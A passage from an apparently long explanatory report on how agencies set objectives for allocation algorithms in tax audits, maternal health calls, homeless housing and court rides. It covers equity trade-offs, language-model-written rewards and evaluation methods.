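Audit revenue also omits deterrence, the tax that people pay because they might be audited. Suppose an algorithm learns that audits of waiters recover little and stops selecting them. If 100,000 waiters find out and each underpays by another $100 a year, the government loses $10 million a year. The algorithm gets no data on this loss because it no longer audits any waiters. Random audits help because they keep everyone at some risk and can reveal the added underpayment.

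Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the effect of audit policy on evasion, which a test on past returns can't capture. They also cite evidence that taxpayers can become less compliant after an audit that finds nothing wrong, so audits might increase evasion by some people rather than deter it.

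## Who gets less when the reward is a total?

Changing what the IRS looks for would change which taxpayers it audits. An agency that hands out help also has to choose how to combine the results for different people, because even a good measure doesn't settle that. Nearly every system described so far adds them up. A total counts each extra listener or job equally, whoever the person is, so an algorithm that maximises the total sends help wherever it raises the measure most, whether the recipients are worse off or better off than other people.

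*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a programme that sends blood sugar monitors to people with diabetes. Patients who are comfortable with technology improve quickly once they have a monitor. Less responsive patients also improve, but they need a monitor for about twice as long. A self-motivated group improves with or without one. A programme that maximises total improvement concentrates on the patients who are comfortable with technology, and the less responsive ones may never get a monitor. Giving each group an equal share would waste some monitors on the self-motivated patients.

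Maximising a total can send every call to one group even when the groups differ only slightly, as in the earlier example of a health service with 100 calls to make. If a call raises the chance of listening by 11 percentage points for women in a city and by 10 for women in nearby villages, the city gets all 100 calls, although splitting them evenly would only lower the expected number of extra listeners from 11 to 10.5.

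### Need and benefit

Anti-poverty programmes, by contrast, usually look for the people in greatest need. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) asked whether those people also gain the most. They used machine learning on data from a charity's cash transfers in Kenya to identify both deprived households and households that would benefit a lot. By economists' standard criteria for social welfare, choosing households by deprivation alone was unattractive unless the planner's preferences were "extremely redistributive".

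One common way to express such preferences is to value a household's consumption c at

c^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

or at the logarithm of c when ρ is 1. The higher ρ is, the more a dollar counts when it goes to someone poor. Suppose a grant would raise one household's spending from $1.00 to $1.20 a day per person and another's from $2.00 to $2.50. With ρ at 0, only the dollars count and the richer household should get the grant. It should still get the grant when ρ is 1, by 0.22 to 0.18. When ρ is 2, the poorer household wins by 0.17 to 0.10. An agency that always helps the poorest household, however little it gains, is acting as if ρ were very large.

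### Three ways to combine the results

Killian and colleagues compare three objectives with a small numerical example. Their numbers would fit a charity with two health workers to place in two villages, North and South. In North, 100 mothers listen to health messages without a health worker, and each worker adds 200. In South, 400 listen without one, and each worker adds 400.

| Workers in North and South | Listeners in North | Listeners in South | Total | Listeners in the worse-off village | Product |
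|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 100 | 1,200 | **1,300** | 100 | 120,000 |
| 1 and 1 | 300 | 800 | 1,100 | 300 | **240,000** |
| 2 and 0 | 500 | 400 | 900 | **400** | 200,000 |

The charity would maximise the total by sending both workers to South. Sending both to North would do the most for the worse-off village, an objective called maximin. Sending one to each would maximise the product of the two results, known as Nash welfare. The total is 200 listeners (15%) below its maximum under Nash welfare and 400 (31%) below it under maximin.

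Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so each worker goes to the village with the larger percentage gain. The first worker would triple the number of listeners in North but only double it in South, so North gets that worker. A second worker would raise North's number by two-thirds but double South's, so South gets the second.

Maximin can be very wasteful when the worse-off group hardly responds to help. If each worker added only 10 listeners in North, a charity using maximin would still send both workers there, gaining 20 listeners and giving up 800 in South. Using Nash welfare, it would send both to South and leave North with none. Whether that is acceptable probably depends on why North responds so little. If few women there have phones, the charity may need to offer a different kind of help, and it couldn't learn that from any of the three objectives.

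### Whom SAHELI called

SAHELI maximises the total number of women who listen each week. ARMMAN wanted its calls to favour women with less schooling and lower incomes, so the designers checked after deployment whether they did. Verma and colleagues found that women with no formal education made up 5.5% of those called and 2.8% of those enrolled, so they were about twice as likely to get a call as the average enrolled woman. Women from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up almost 40% of those called and around 30% of those enrolled.

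The charity had hoped for this, but nothing in the reward required it. SAHELI used details such as income to predict how each woman would behave, and the women it ranked highest happened to include many of those ARMMAN wanted to reach. If newer data had suggested that calls did more for women with more schooling, the calls would have shifted towards them. The check also predates ARMMAN's move to decision-focused learning, which may have changed who gets called. Verma and colleagues mention building priority for particular groups into the objective, but leave it to future work.

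SAHELI's designers could not check whether the system treated women differently by caste or religion, because ARMMAN doesn't collect either. India's official principles for responsible AI call for non-discrimination on both. Leaving caste and religion out of the records protects women's privacy and keeps the model from using them directly. But a model can still treat castes differently through income, language or schooling, and without the data nobody can tell whether it does. Researchers addressed a similar gap in American tax records by estimating race from names and neighbourhoods, but SAHELI's designers worked with anonymised data.

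### Rules that remove people before the ranking

An algorithm can rank only the people on its list, so a rule that removes someone from the list gives her outcomes zero weight without changing the reward.

SAHELI does not select a woman for a health worker's call if she has listened to no recorded messages for six weeks. ARMMAN's staff knew that many of these women's listed phone numbers were wrong or out of service, or belonged to people who weren't pregnant, so health workers would waste time calling them. But some of the women may have problems that a health worker could fix. Of the 134 survey respondents who remembered a health worker's call, 11 said they listened more regularly because the call had led to a better time slot, and four because it had led to a corrected phone number. A woman whose messages always arrive at a bad time may listen to none for six weeks, and SAHELI will then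 not select her for the call that could change the time.

Kilkari's rule has a bigger effect, because women who hear less than a quarter of the message for six weeks stop getting messages. Lalan and colleagues explain that a service with millions of subscribers can't keep calling dead numbers, and that new women are always joining, so the freed capacity gets used. *Optimising the reach of mobile health messaging programmes* (Mohan, Bashingwa and colleagues, 2022) reports that the period of low listening allowed before a woman is dropped has varied between six and 12 weeks, depending on the demand for new subscriptions and the capacity of the system.

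Among women who joined in 2018 and answered at least one of their first six calls, 61% left the service before the child's first birthday. Of those who left, the programme had removed 67% for low listening and 22% for not answering, and only 10% had unsubscribed. Many other women never got onto the list. The software rejected about 70% of the 13.6 million records it received from government registers that year, mostly because of invalid dates or duplicate phone numbers. A duplicate number can mean that a clerk entered one woman twice or that two pregnant women share a phone.

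Kilkari doesn't hold details of subscribers' income or schooling, so it is hard to tell which subscribers it loses. The best evidence comes from a trial in Madhya Pradesh in which nobody was removed for low listening. Mohan, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Can health information through mobile phones close the divide in health behaviours*, found that five call attempts reached 60% of women in the richest fifth of the sample but only 40% in the poorest fifth. The poorest women, those with no schooling and those from officially disadvantaged castes and tribes were also less likely to hear at least half the content. Possible reasons include more frequent changes of phone number, flat batteries and poor network coverage. The researchers warn that the national service's removal rule could affect these women most.

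Poor coverage alone can make a willing listener look uninterested. According to *Analyzing and Predicting Low-Listenership Trends in a Large-Scale Mobile Health Program*, about 90% of calls to the keenest listeners connected, but only 20% of calls to the least engaged did. Suppose two women each answer 30% of the calls that reach their phones, and Kilkari tries each of them up to nine times a week. If 90% of calls to the first woman connect, she misses about 6% of her weekly messages and has almost no chance of missing six in a row, the point at which Kilkari removes a subscriber. If 20% of calls to the second woman connect, she misses 57% of her messages and has about a two in three chance of missing six in a row during the 72 weeks. This calculation treats every attempt as independent, and network failures that last for days would increase her risk. One real subscriber answered every call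 that got through, yet technical failures made her miss up to five weeks of messages in a row.

Kilkari's call records show whether a line was busy, or a phone was switched off or out of coverage. The programme could therefore ignore weeks of poor coverage when counting to six, though it would then keep some dead numbers for longer. The 2023 study suggests spreading the attempts over more days for women whose calls are prone to technical failures.

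Removing subscribers who don't listen also makes a service look better than it is. If 60 of 100 subscribers listen and the programme drops 20 who don't, the share who listen rises from 60% to 75%, even though the number of listeners hasn't changed. Dasgupta and colleagues similarly excluded women who dropped out during the trial from their comparison of call times, so the pick-up rates they report describe only those who stayed.

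### Equity inside a restless bandit

Killian and colleagues built maximin and Nash welfare into the restless bandit, the kind of model that SAHELI uses. In their methods, the planner defines groups, divides the budget of calls between them, and then calls the people with the highest Whittle indexes in each group. For maximin, the planner assigns the calls one at a time, each to the group with the lowest expected average reward so far. Inequality within a group can persist, because the planner still maximises a total inside each group.

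Nash welfare is biased towards small groups. Suppose help raises a person's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9. Helping one person in a group of ten raises the group's total from 5 to 5.4, or 8%. In a group of 100 similar people, it raises the total from 50 to 50.4, or 0.8%. The small group therefore gets help first, although its members are no worse off. Using averages instead of totals doesn't remove the bias, since the percentages stay the same. Killian and colleagues correct for this by copying members of the smaller groups at random until all the groups are the same size, calculating how to divide the budget, and then scaling each group's share back to its real size.

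The tests of these equitable methods were all simulations. One modelled 200 mothers in a health message programme with 60 calls a week for 20 weeks. The mothers belonged to three groups that differed in how likely a call was to increase their listening. The equitable methods made average results across the groups two to four times more equal than maximising the total did, as measured by the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1. Their total reward was at most 15% lower.

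That loss could be larger than it sounds, because total reward includes listening that would happen without any calls. If mothers' listening would total 80 points with no calls and 100 under the best plan, a plan that reaches 85 loses 15% of the total reward but three-quarters of what calls could add.

In a different simulation, with 100 people in five groups, the amount of total reward lost under maximin depended on the budget. With 20 people helped in each period, maximin made results about 20 times more equal and lost almost no total reward. With 33, it lost more, because it gave more of the help to two groups that barely responded. The corrected version of Nash welfare mostly avoided this by concentrating help on the three groups that did respond.

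All of these calculations assume that the planner knows how each person will respond. SAHELI's predictions were rough, so a real programme could easily misjudge which group is worst off or how much a call would help that group. The programme would also need to record each person's group, but ARMMAN chose not to record caste or religion.

### Who gets a home in Los Angeles

In June 2024, more than 75,000 people were homeless in Los Angeles County, which had about 28,600 units of permanent housing for them, many already occupied. Case managers have relied on a survey that scores each person's vulnerability from 0 to 17. Under the cut-offs its developer recommended, people who score 8 or more get priority for permanent housing with support services, those who score 4 to 7 qualify for a short-term rent subsidy, and those below 4 qualify only for services. *Learning Resource Allocation Policies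 from Observational Data* (2022) calls such a policy a "resource eligibility structure" because the score determines from the start what a person can get.

The score ranks people by need, and its designers didn't base it on evidence about who benefits from housing. Outcomes after housing have also differed by race. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) cites an official finding that Black and White people in Los Angeles got housing at equal rates, but Black people returned to homelessness at twice the rate of White people.

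Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, propose a waiting list for each type of housing. A person with characteristics x joins the list for the option t that maximises

mₜ(x) − μₜ

where mₜ(x) is the estimated chance of a good outcome with that option, and μₜ is a price that reflects how scarce it is. When a home becomes free, it goes to whoever has waited longest on that list. Suppose the price is 10 percentage points for a rent subsidy, 25 for permanent housing and zero for no housing.

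| Person | Good outcome with no housing | With a rent subsidy | With permanent housing | Joins the list for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 40% | 55% | 75% | Permanent housing |
| Omar | 70% | 78% | 85% | Neither |
| Ruth | 30% | 45% | 50% | Rent subsidy |

Ruth is the most likely to become homeless again without help, but permanent housing would do less for her than for Lena. To make allocation fairer, the method adjusts the prices for each racial group. One version requires each minority group to be at least as likely as White people to get each type of housing, and another requires each minority group's outcomes to be at least as good as White people's.

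The researchers tested the policies on records of 63,764 people assessed between 2015 and 2019. They trained the policies on the first three years of records and applied them to the last two. A good outcome meant no recorded return to homelessness within two years.

| Policy | Good outcomes |
|---|---|
| No housing for anyone | 54.25% |
| What case managers actually did | 59.46% |
| Cut-offs on the vulnerability score | 59.80% |
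| Highest total | 62.53% |
| Highest total, with minority priority in allocation | 62.51% |
| Highest total, with minority priority in outcomes | 62.53% |

Maximising the total would have helped roughly 500 more people a year to leave homelessness than the case managers' choices did. The policy with the highest total did not meet a requirement for fairness in allocation. For example, it was slightly less likely to give permanent housing to Black people than to White people. Adding the requirement reduced the share of good outcomes by 0.02 percentage points, or about three people a year on the same scale. One possible reason the reduction was so small is that people just above and just below a cut-off gain nearly the same amount from housing, so exchanging some of them barely changes the total.

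Tang and colleagues had worried that a policy built to maximise good outcomes would pass over vulnerable people who benefit little from housing. In these data, the most vulnerable people tended to benefit most, so the policy gave them priority. Ruth's case was not typical in Los Angeles, though it might be elsewhere.

The researchers reported their results before anyone had used these policies to house people. The records show only what happened to each person with the help they got, so the researchers had to estimate the outcomes of every other option with a statistical model. The smallest racial category had too few people for the model to make accurate estimates.

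The reward is also a proxy. The county doesn't track returns to homelessness directly, so the researchers inferred them from later contact with shelters or street outreach teams. Someone who left the county, went to prison or slept where no outreach worker found them would count as a success. If people in one racial group were more likely to avoid shelters, their outcomes would look better than they were, and a policy that required equal outcomes could give that group too little housing.

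## Can officials and communities say what the reward should be?

Researchers could calculate how many successful housing placements Los Angeles would lose under a fairness rule, but they could not calculate whether the county should adopt it. Somebody has to say how much equal treatment is worth compared with more successful placements overall. People often resist answering such questions. Greek officials, for example, would not say how many visitors they would give up to keep out one infected traveller.

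Researchers have tried to get around this by asking people to choose between plans and working out the weights from their choices. They have also tried letting people describe what they want in ordinary language and having an AI model write the reward. None of the systems in this section was making decisions about real people when its designers described it.

### Choosing between plans

When nobody states a preference about how to divide spending between groups, a programme can end up spending more on one group than another. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used 22,283 past cases to simulate a programme of free rides to court in Santa Clara County. The county would spend $80,000 on rides, at $5 a mile, wherever each dollar raised attendance the most. It would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese residents tend to live farther from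 the courthouse and their rides would cost more.

The programme's objective includes a penalty for unequal spending, which determines how many court appearances narrowing this gap is worth. In the team's later simulations, each court appearance was worth 1 and the penalty weight, λ, was 0.004. Bringing a group's average spending $1 closer to the overall average was therefore worth four appearances per 1,000 clients.

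Few officials could say whether four is the right number, but they could choose between plans. Suppose plan A gets 620 of 1,000 clients to court and spends $3 less than average on each Vietnamese client. Plan B gets 612 to court with a gap of $1, and plan C gets 600 to court with no gap. An official who prefers B to A would give up eight appearances to narrow the gap by $2, so her λ is at least 0.004, counting only this group's penalty. If she also prefers B to C, she wouldn't give up another 12 appearances to remove the last $1, so her λ is at most 0.012. More comparisons would narrow the range.

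Chohlas-Wood and colleagues put a similar choice to 136 Americans who matched the national population by age, sex and ethnicity. They read about an invented county, half Black and half white, where Black residents lived farther from the courthouse and rides for them cost more. Participants chose how to balance the number of people who would avoid jail against the share of rides that went to Black clients. The vast majority accepted that fewer people would avoid jail so that Black clients could get more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans gave Black clients about half the rides, but answers varied widely within each party.

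People will answer such questions, but a county would still have to decide whose answers to use. The participants were neither Santa Clara officials nor clients who needed a ride. Their answers also can't be put directly into the objective, because the survey asked about shares of rides and the penalty concerns spending. If rides for Black clients cost more than rides for other clients, giving Black clients half the rides means spending more than half the money on them.

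The team also tested whether an algorithm would follow a spending preference while it was still learning who benefited from a ride. In each of 2,000 simulations, the algorithm offered 1,000 white and Vietnamese clients a ride, a transit voucher or nothing, with an average budget of $5 per client. Thompson sampling and an optimistic method, which acts on a high estimate of what each option can achieve, both lost less reward than a randomised trial and learned better policies for later use. The table shows how far average spending on Vietnamese clients fell below $5.

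| Algorithm | Gap with no penalty | Gap with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic method | $3.36 | $2.21 |
| Thompson sampling | $2.19 | $1.21 |
| Best estimate so far, with occasional random choices | $2.38 | $1.29 |

The penalty narrowed the gap by about a dollar whichever algorithm the team used. Switching from the optimistic method to Thompson sampling narrowed it by about as much without any penalty. If a county debated the penalty in public but left the choice of algorithm to its engineers, the public would be debating only part of what determines the gap.

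Even if a community agreed on λ, the county might not be able to use it, because American law forbids agencies from considering race in many allocation decisions. Officials might have to base the penalty on neighbourhood or income instead.

### From a sentence to a reward

In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that would let health experts type a request to change whom a system like SAHELI favours. They tested the method only in simulation, with anonymised records of 7,668 mothers from ARMMAN's programme.

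One of their requests was to keep prioritising everyone but "slightly focus on the oldest" women. The process starts by giving this request to a large language model, Google's Gemini Pro, along with a list of what ARMMAN records about each woman, such as her age group, income and schooling. The model replies with a line of code that defines the reward. If s is 1 when a woman listens that week and 0 when she doesn't, one of its replies was

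0.6s + 0.4s × (1 if she is in the oldest age group, otherwise 0)

A week of listening then counts as 1 for a woman in the oldest group and 0.6 for anyone else.

Next, a planner learns in simulation whom to call under this reward, and a program reports what share of total listening came from each age, income and education group. The language model compares these reports for two candidate rewards, picks the reward that better fits the request, and uses it as an example when writing two more. In one run, the oldest women accounted for 28.2% of listening under a candidate that favoured three age groups, and 31.7% under a candidate that favoured only two. The model picked the second candidate.

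To score the method, the researchers wrote their own reward for each of 16 requests. A score of 0 means that the calls did no better by that reward than calling women at random, and 1 means that they did as well as calls planned with the researchers' reward itself. Rewarding all listening equally, as SAHELI does, scored an average of 0.57. The language model's first attempts scored 0.87 and its revised ones 0.93. (The published scores for the individual requests average slightly less, 0.85 and 0.92.)

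These scores measure agreement with the researchers' reading of each request, which a health worker might not share. The request about older women asked for a slight focus on them. The researchers' own reward was 0.1s, plus 2s for the oldest group, so a week of listening by one of the oldest women counted 21 times as much as a week by anyone else. One of the language model's revised rewards made it count 1.2 times as much, which seems closer to the words of the request. The test was also easier than it looks, because the sample instructions that Behari and colleagues published include a worked example with the same weights, 0.1 and 2, that they used in all 16 of their own rewards.

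A vaguer request, to infer which women might be hard to reach for technical reasons, shows another weakness in the scoring. The researchers had in mind women whose phone belonged to a husband or another relative. On average, only about 6% of the features in the model's revised rewards were ones the researchers had used, yet these rewards scored 0.92. Behari and colleagues suggest that the model may have found features that correlate with the intended ones. If so, a health worker could get roughly the right calls only because of that correlation, and the calls might go wrong in a district where it doesn't hold.

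The researchers tested requests only in English, although real use in India would need local languages. They expect health experts to monitor which groups benefit under each reward and to intervene when a request is unclear.

### Groups that nobody mentioned

With a fixed number of calls, giving priority to some women takes calls from others. In one simulation from *Balancing Act*, by Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, a request to prioritise women with low incomes increased listening among those women but reduced it among highly educated women, whom the request hadn't mentioned. Because income and education are related, changing the weight on one also shifts calls between women with different levels of the other, which the person typing the request can't easily see.

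Requests that name two groups cause a different problem, because they can be ambiguous. "Prioritise low-income women and older women" could mean giving extra weight for each characteristic, or giving weight only to women who have both, in which case a young woman with a low income gets none. Verma and colleagues found that the Decision-Language Model sometimes chose a reward that benefited one named group and harmed the other, when another candidate reward would have been better for both.

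In their alternative, the language model only proposes 20 candidate rewards, and a separate program scores each one against every part of the request. The user then decides whether to pick the candidate with the largest sum of scores, the largest product or the best score for the worse-served group. Killian and colleagues compared the same three rules. The scores come from simulations and contain errors, but if every score is within about 10% of its true value, the chosen reward is at least 81% as good as the best candidate by the user's rule.

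The user can also ask the program to keep the distribution of listening unchanged for characteristics the request doesn't mention. The researchers tested this with 2,100 simulated women and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The women's characteristics and their behaviour without calls came from ARMMAN's records, but the researchers invented the effects of calls because real calls were too rare to estimate their effects well. In the table, the gain is the percentage increase in listening by the groups the request named, added together when there were two. The shift measures how far listening moved between groups the request left out.

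| Method | Gain for groups named | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.8 | 0.30 |
| Decision-Language Model, told in words to avoid shifts | −0.3 | 0.28 |
| Separate scoring | 13.1 | 0.32 |
| Separate scoring, with shifts included in the score | 15.4 | 0.10 |

Telling the language model to avoid side effects removed the benefit to the named groups and barely reduced the shift. Separate scoring doubled the benefit, but it reduced side effects only when the user listed the characteristics to protect. The test covered age, income and education. ARMMAN doesn't record caste or religion, so no user could protect those characteristics this way.

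Verma and colleagues call their method a "social choice" model, after the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how to combine different people's preferences, as in an election. In their tests, however, the "voters" were the parts of a single user's request. The tests therefore show how one person can balance several aims, but not how health workers and mothers could settle a disagreement. Verma and colleagues mention requests from several users as a possible extension.

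### Training on uncertain preferences

A charity may not want to send private records to a commercial AI company, so it may need a small model it can run itself. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to write rewards. Each training example contained a request, two candidate rewards and a judgment about which fitted better.

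They argue that collecting more judgments will not remove the uncertainty, because people disagree and the same person may answer differently on another day. Their training method therefore treats each judgment as approximate. If a share q of the judgments favours one reward, the method assumes that the true share could lie anywhere from

q − √(ρ·q(1 − q)) to q + √(ρ·q(1 − q))

and trains on whichever end of that range is worse for the model's current prediction. The designer sets ρ, which controls the width of the range. When ρ is 0.1, a 60% majority could really be anything from 45% to 75%, so it may not be a majority at all. A 95% majority could be anything from 88% to 100%. The model therefore becomes confident only about pairs on which the judgments are clear.

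Another language model made the 9,500 judgments on 190 requests, because human judgments were too expensive. The researchers asked that model about each pair ten times and used the variation in its answers to measure uncertainty. That variation could be quite different from the disagreement between health workers.

In simulation, calls planned with the best version of the new method scored 5,797 by the rewards that Behari and colleagues had written. Ordinary training scored 5,465, and the Decision-Language Model, which used a larger commercial model, scored 6,073. When the researchers corrupted the judgments as though 30% of them had been reversed, the new method's score rose to 5,905 and ordinary training's rose to 5,707. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added noise kept the model from learning accidental patterns. The higher scores also suggest that the original judgments were a poor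 guide to what the researchers wanted.

One request was to favour both young and elderly women. After ordinary training, the model wrote a reward that also favoured women with little schooling or a low income. The new method dropped income but kept schooling, though neither was in the request. For a request about "midday" calls, only one of the two methods counted the slot that starts at 10:30 as midday. In a case like that, it would be simpler to ask the health worker what she meant.

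### How far New York's residents took part

Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Queue*, set out to involve the people affected in designing the reward. Their programs would sort complaints to New York City's Department of Buildings about boilers, heating, scaffolds and other hazards, for example by deciding whether to escalate a complaint or defer it. They tested the programs on past data and in simulation, and describe them as prototypes. The reward is

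α₁·speed − α₂·cost + α₃·equity + α₄·retention

where the weights add up to 1 and retention refers to keeping housing units. The equity term is a penalty for any difference between richer and poorer neighbourhoods in the rate of correct escalations. When the researchers gave it weight, one algorithm came close to treating neighbourhoods equally and handled about 4% to 7% fewer complaints. The learning algorithms didn't always improve on current practice, and the department's existing rule beat them on elevator complaints.

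The department's staff helped define the actions a program could take. The researchers also consulted tenant organisations in the South Bronx and Central Brooklyn, whose members were frustrated that the city acknowledged complaints without visible follow-up and were sceptical of opaque algorithms. According to Aldridge and colleagues, these views led them to include retention in the reward and to recommend that people who complain get an explanation of the decision. They don't report how many tenants took part or how they gathered the tenants' views, and they don't say that tenants chose any of the weights. The tenants seem to have influenced what the reward included, but the researchers decided how much each part counted.

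The study recommends that the city publish the weights for democratic review. That would be useful, but it wouldn't expose errors in the terms themselves, and the equity term appears to contain a serious one. Poorer neighbourhoods report fewer of their problems, so the researchers want to compare escalations with the true number of incidents instead of complaints. They estimate that residents report a share of incidents equal to 1 − D/C, where C is the number of complaints and D is the number that duplicate an earlier one. They then divide C by that share to estimate the true number of incidents.

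Suppose two neighbourhoods each file 100 complaints, of which 50 are duplicates in the first and 10 in the second. The formula estimates 200 incidents in the first neighbourhood and 111 in the second. But duplicates are a sign that residents report readily, and removing them would leave 50 incidents in the first and 90 in the second. The correction therefore favours the neighbourhood whose residents report more readily, which is the opposite of what the researchers intended. A tenant who voted to put more weight on "equity" would have had no reason to suspect this. The researchers elsewhere describe the correction as future work, so their results may not depend on it.

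### Who should control the objective

The economist Maximilian Kasy, who helped to design exploration sampling and the Jordan trial, thinks that the most important question about any such system is who chooses what it maximises. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, starts from the fact that an AI system maximises one measurable objective, while people want different things. Almost any choice of objective therefore creates winners and losers. To judge whether a change is good overall, someone has to weigh the gains against the losses:

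dF = Σ ωᵢ·dVᵢ

Here dVᵢ is the change in person i's welfare, ωᵢ is the weight on that person, and dF is the change in society's welfare. Suppose a policy gives a rich person €100 and costs a poor person €40. It is an improvement only if an extra euro for the poor person counts less than 2.5 times as much as one for the rich person.

The same calculation also works in reverse, inferring the trade-off from the policy. A government that adopts this policy is acting as though the ratio were below 2.5, even if its officials have declined to state a trade-off. Kasy suggests that weights inferred this way measure whose interests have power.

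Kasy concludes that the people affected by an automated decision should share control of its objective. In *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy (2025) adds that when AI does harm, the system has usually succeeded at an objective that suits the people who control it, although public debate, influenced by computer science, often treats the harm as a technical failure. Kasy is mainly concerned with private profit, but the Jordan trial shows a milder version of the problem in a charity. The algorithm was rewarded for formal jobs mainly because the charity and its donors wanted them, although many participants preferred informal work.

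Kasy has other forms of control in mind besides elections, and Autor (2026) picks out two in a review of the book. In one, randomly selected citizens deliberate, as on a jury. In the other, each person can vote on every policy question or lend that vote to someone else, and take it back at any time. Kasy contrasts these with the "mere consulting role" that people usually have in participatory design, where those in charge can overrule them. According to the published account, the tenants in New York had a consulting role.

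Kasy also argues that the public can make these decisions without understanding the algorithms, because different algorithms give roughly the same predictions and most social problems come from the objective. That may be true of prediction, which the passage is about, but it is less true of systems that learn by acting on people. In the Santa Clara simulations, the choice of algorithm affected the spending gap about as much as the penalty did. Citizens would therefore need someone to show them the likely results of a whole system, as well as its stated aims.

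### The case for leaving it to officials

Unlike company owners, public officials answer to elected politicians, courts and auditors. They can also consider facts that no formula includes, and change course when circumstances change. Autor doubts that readers will put much faith in representative democracy now, and notes that Kasy doesn't fully settle whether the argument is specific to AI or applies to concentrated corporate power in general. A public agency that already has democratic oversight may not need a new body to set each objective.

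Explicit weights can also create disagreements that don't need to be settled to make a decision. In the earlier example, plan B is the best of the three for anyone whose λ lies between 0.004 and 0.012. Two members of a county board could agree on plan B but argue for months over whether λ should be 0.005 or 0.011. A published weight of 0.005 would also look far more exact than anyone's opinion is. Choosing among the three plans narrows an official's λ only to a threefold range, and the wide spread of answers in the survey suggests that a board could easily contain members whose ranges don't overlap.

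Both objections are reasons to ask officials to choose between complete plans, as the Greek team did when it designed the laboratory network. This works well for a decision an agency makes once, but a learning algorithm keeps applying its weights after prices, budgets and needs have changed. Under next year's budget, λ values of 0.005 and 0.011 might lead to very different plans. The board would then have to settle on a weight or meet regularly to choose again.

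Accountability also requires a record of what officials chose. The IRS answers to Congress, but congressional investigators found that it had not documented which trade-offs it made when it redesigned its research audits. Accountability is therefore a reason for officials to state their weights, or at least to record the plans they rejected.

An objective can only rank the options that the system offers, no matter who controls it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that discouraging judges from issuing arrest warrants for missed court dates may be a simpler and more effective way to keep people out of jail. No choice of λ in a programme of free rides could have led to that policy.

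## How can anyone tell whether an allocation system worked?

After deploying a system, an agency needs to find out whether the system collected more reward than the old rule would have and whether it improved the outcome that the reward stands for. A system can collect more reward without improving that outcome. SAHELI raised listening, but nobody has shown that it improved health.

Even the first is hard to establish, because an agency sees only what happened under the rule it used. Greece knew how many infected travellers Eva found, but it had to estimate the number that other rules would have found.

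### What another rule would have caught

Suppose a border authority tests 500 of 1,000 type-A travellers, chosen at random, and finds 10 infected. It also tests 100 of 1,000 type-B travellers, chosen at random, and finds 1 infected. How many infected travellers would it have found by spreading the same 600 tests at random across all 2,000 travellers?

As in the earlier tax example, each case found stands for one divided by its chance of selection. The authority can therefore estimate the total number infected as

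10/0.5 + 1/0.1 = 20 + 10 = 30.

Random testing would give each of the 2,000 travellers a 30% chance of being tested, so it would catch about 9 of the 30 who were infected. The authority's rule caught 11, about 22% more.

In general, inverse propensity weighting estimates what another rule would have achieved as

Σ (qᵢ/πᵢ)·yᵢ, summed over the people whom the system selected,

where πᵢ is the chance that the system selected person i, qᵢ is the chance that the other rule would have, and yᵢ is the result. Person i enters the sum with probability πᵢ, so her average contribution is πᵢ × (qᵢ/πᵢ)·yᵢ, or qᵢ·yᵢ. That is also her average contribution under the other rule. In the example, the weights are 0.3/0.5 for type A and 0.3/0.1 for type B, which gives 6 + 3 = 9. The calculation needs no theory of who gets infected, only the chances of selection.

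This method works only if everyone the other rule might select had some chance of being selected under the rule in use. If the authority had never tested type B, the sum would include none of their infections, and the authority's rule would look better than it was.

A tiny chance of being tested is almost as bad as no chance. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 type-B travellers are infected and the authority tests only one. In 99 cases out of 100 the test is negative, and the estimated number of type-B infections is zero. Otherwise it is 1,000. The average is 10, which is correct, but no single estimate is close. Even in the original example, one more positive among type B would raise the estimated total to 40, and random testing would then have caught 12, as many as the authority did.

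Eva's exploratory tests made this kind of estimate possible by giving travellers from low-risk countries a reasonable chance of selection. Bastani and colleagues used the share of each country's arrivals tested each day as πᵢ. Many people who filled in the form never travelled, so the team estimated arrivals from the share of selected travellers who turned up. They also excluded the 0.6% of arrivals whom border agents had tested on their own initiative.

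To limit noise, the designers dropped the cases with the largest 2.5% of weights from both Eva's total and the other rule's. The other rule would have tested those cases much more heavily than Eva did, so if Eva was missing infections there, dropping them makes Eva look better. The comparison also put Eva at a disadvantage, because the rules based on national statistics used figures that had been cleaned up afterward, and because it assumed that Greece would have grey-listed the same countries on the same days without Eva. The published margins of error are probably too wide, because the designers allowed for perfect correlation between nearby days, although the correlation they estimated was never above about 0.25.

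### If the same algorithm ran again

A single run of a learning algorithm can also beat the algorithm's average by luck. Suppose an algorithm chooses which letter to send people. In nine runs out of ten it settles on a letter that 30% of people answer, and in the tenth it gets stuck on one that 20% answer, so the average response rate is 29%. An agency that runs it once on 10,000 people will probably see about 30%, with a standard 95% confidence interval from 29.1% to 30.9%. Intervals calculated this way would miss the true average more than half the time, because they treat the 10,000 replies as independent when early replies affected which letter later people got.

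*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* proposes estimating each option's rewards from the data, running the whole algorithm many times in a simulation built from those estimates, and averaging the results. A confidence interval for the average reward must also allow for errors in the simulation. If a one-point change in one option's success rate changes the simulated average by 0.8 points, a two-point error in that rate puts the average off by 1.6 points. In tests that included a simulation based on a Ugandan trial of payments for answering phone surveys, these intervals contained the true average about as often as they should, while standard intervals often missed it more than they should.

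The method assumes that each option's rewards follow the same pattern throughout. That assumption may hold for reminder letters, but it would not have held for infection rates in the summer of 2020.

### Why trials of allocation rules are noisy

Inverse propensity weighting doesn't work directly for a system like SAHELI because it calls the women with the highest scores, so each woman's chance of a call, given everyone's scores, is either zero or one. Researchers can instead run a randomised trial, in which they divide people into groups at random and use a different rule to allocate help within each group.

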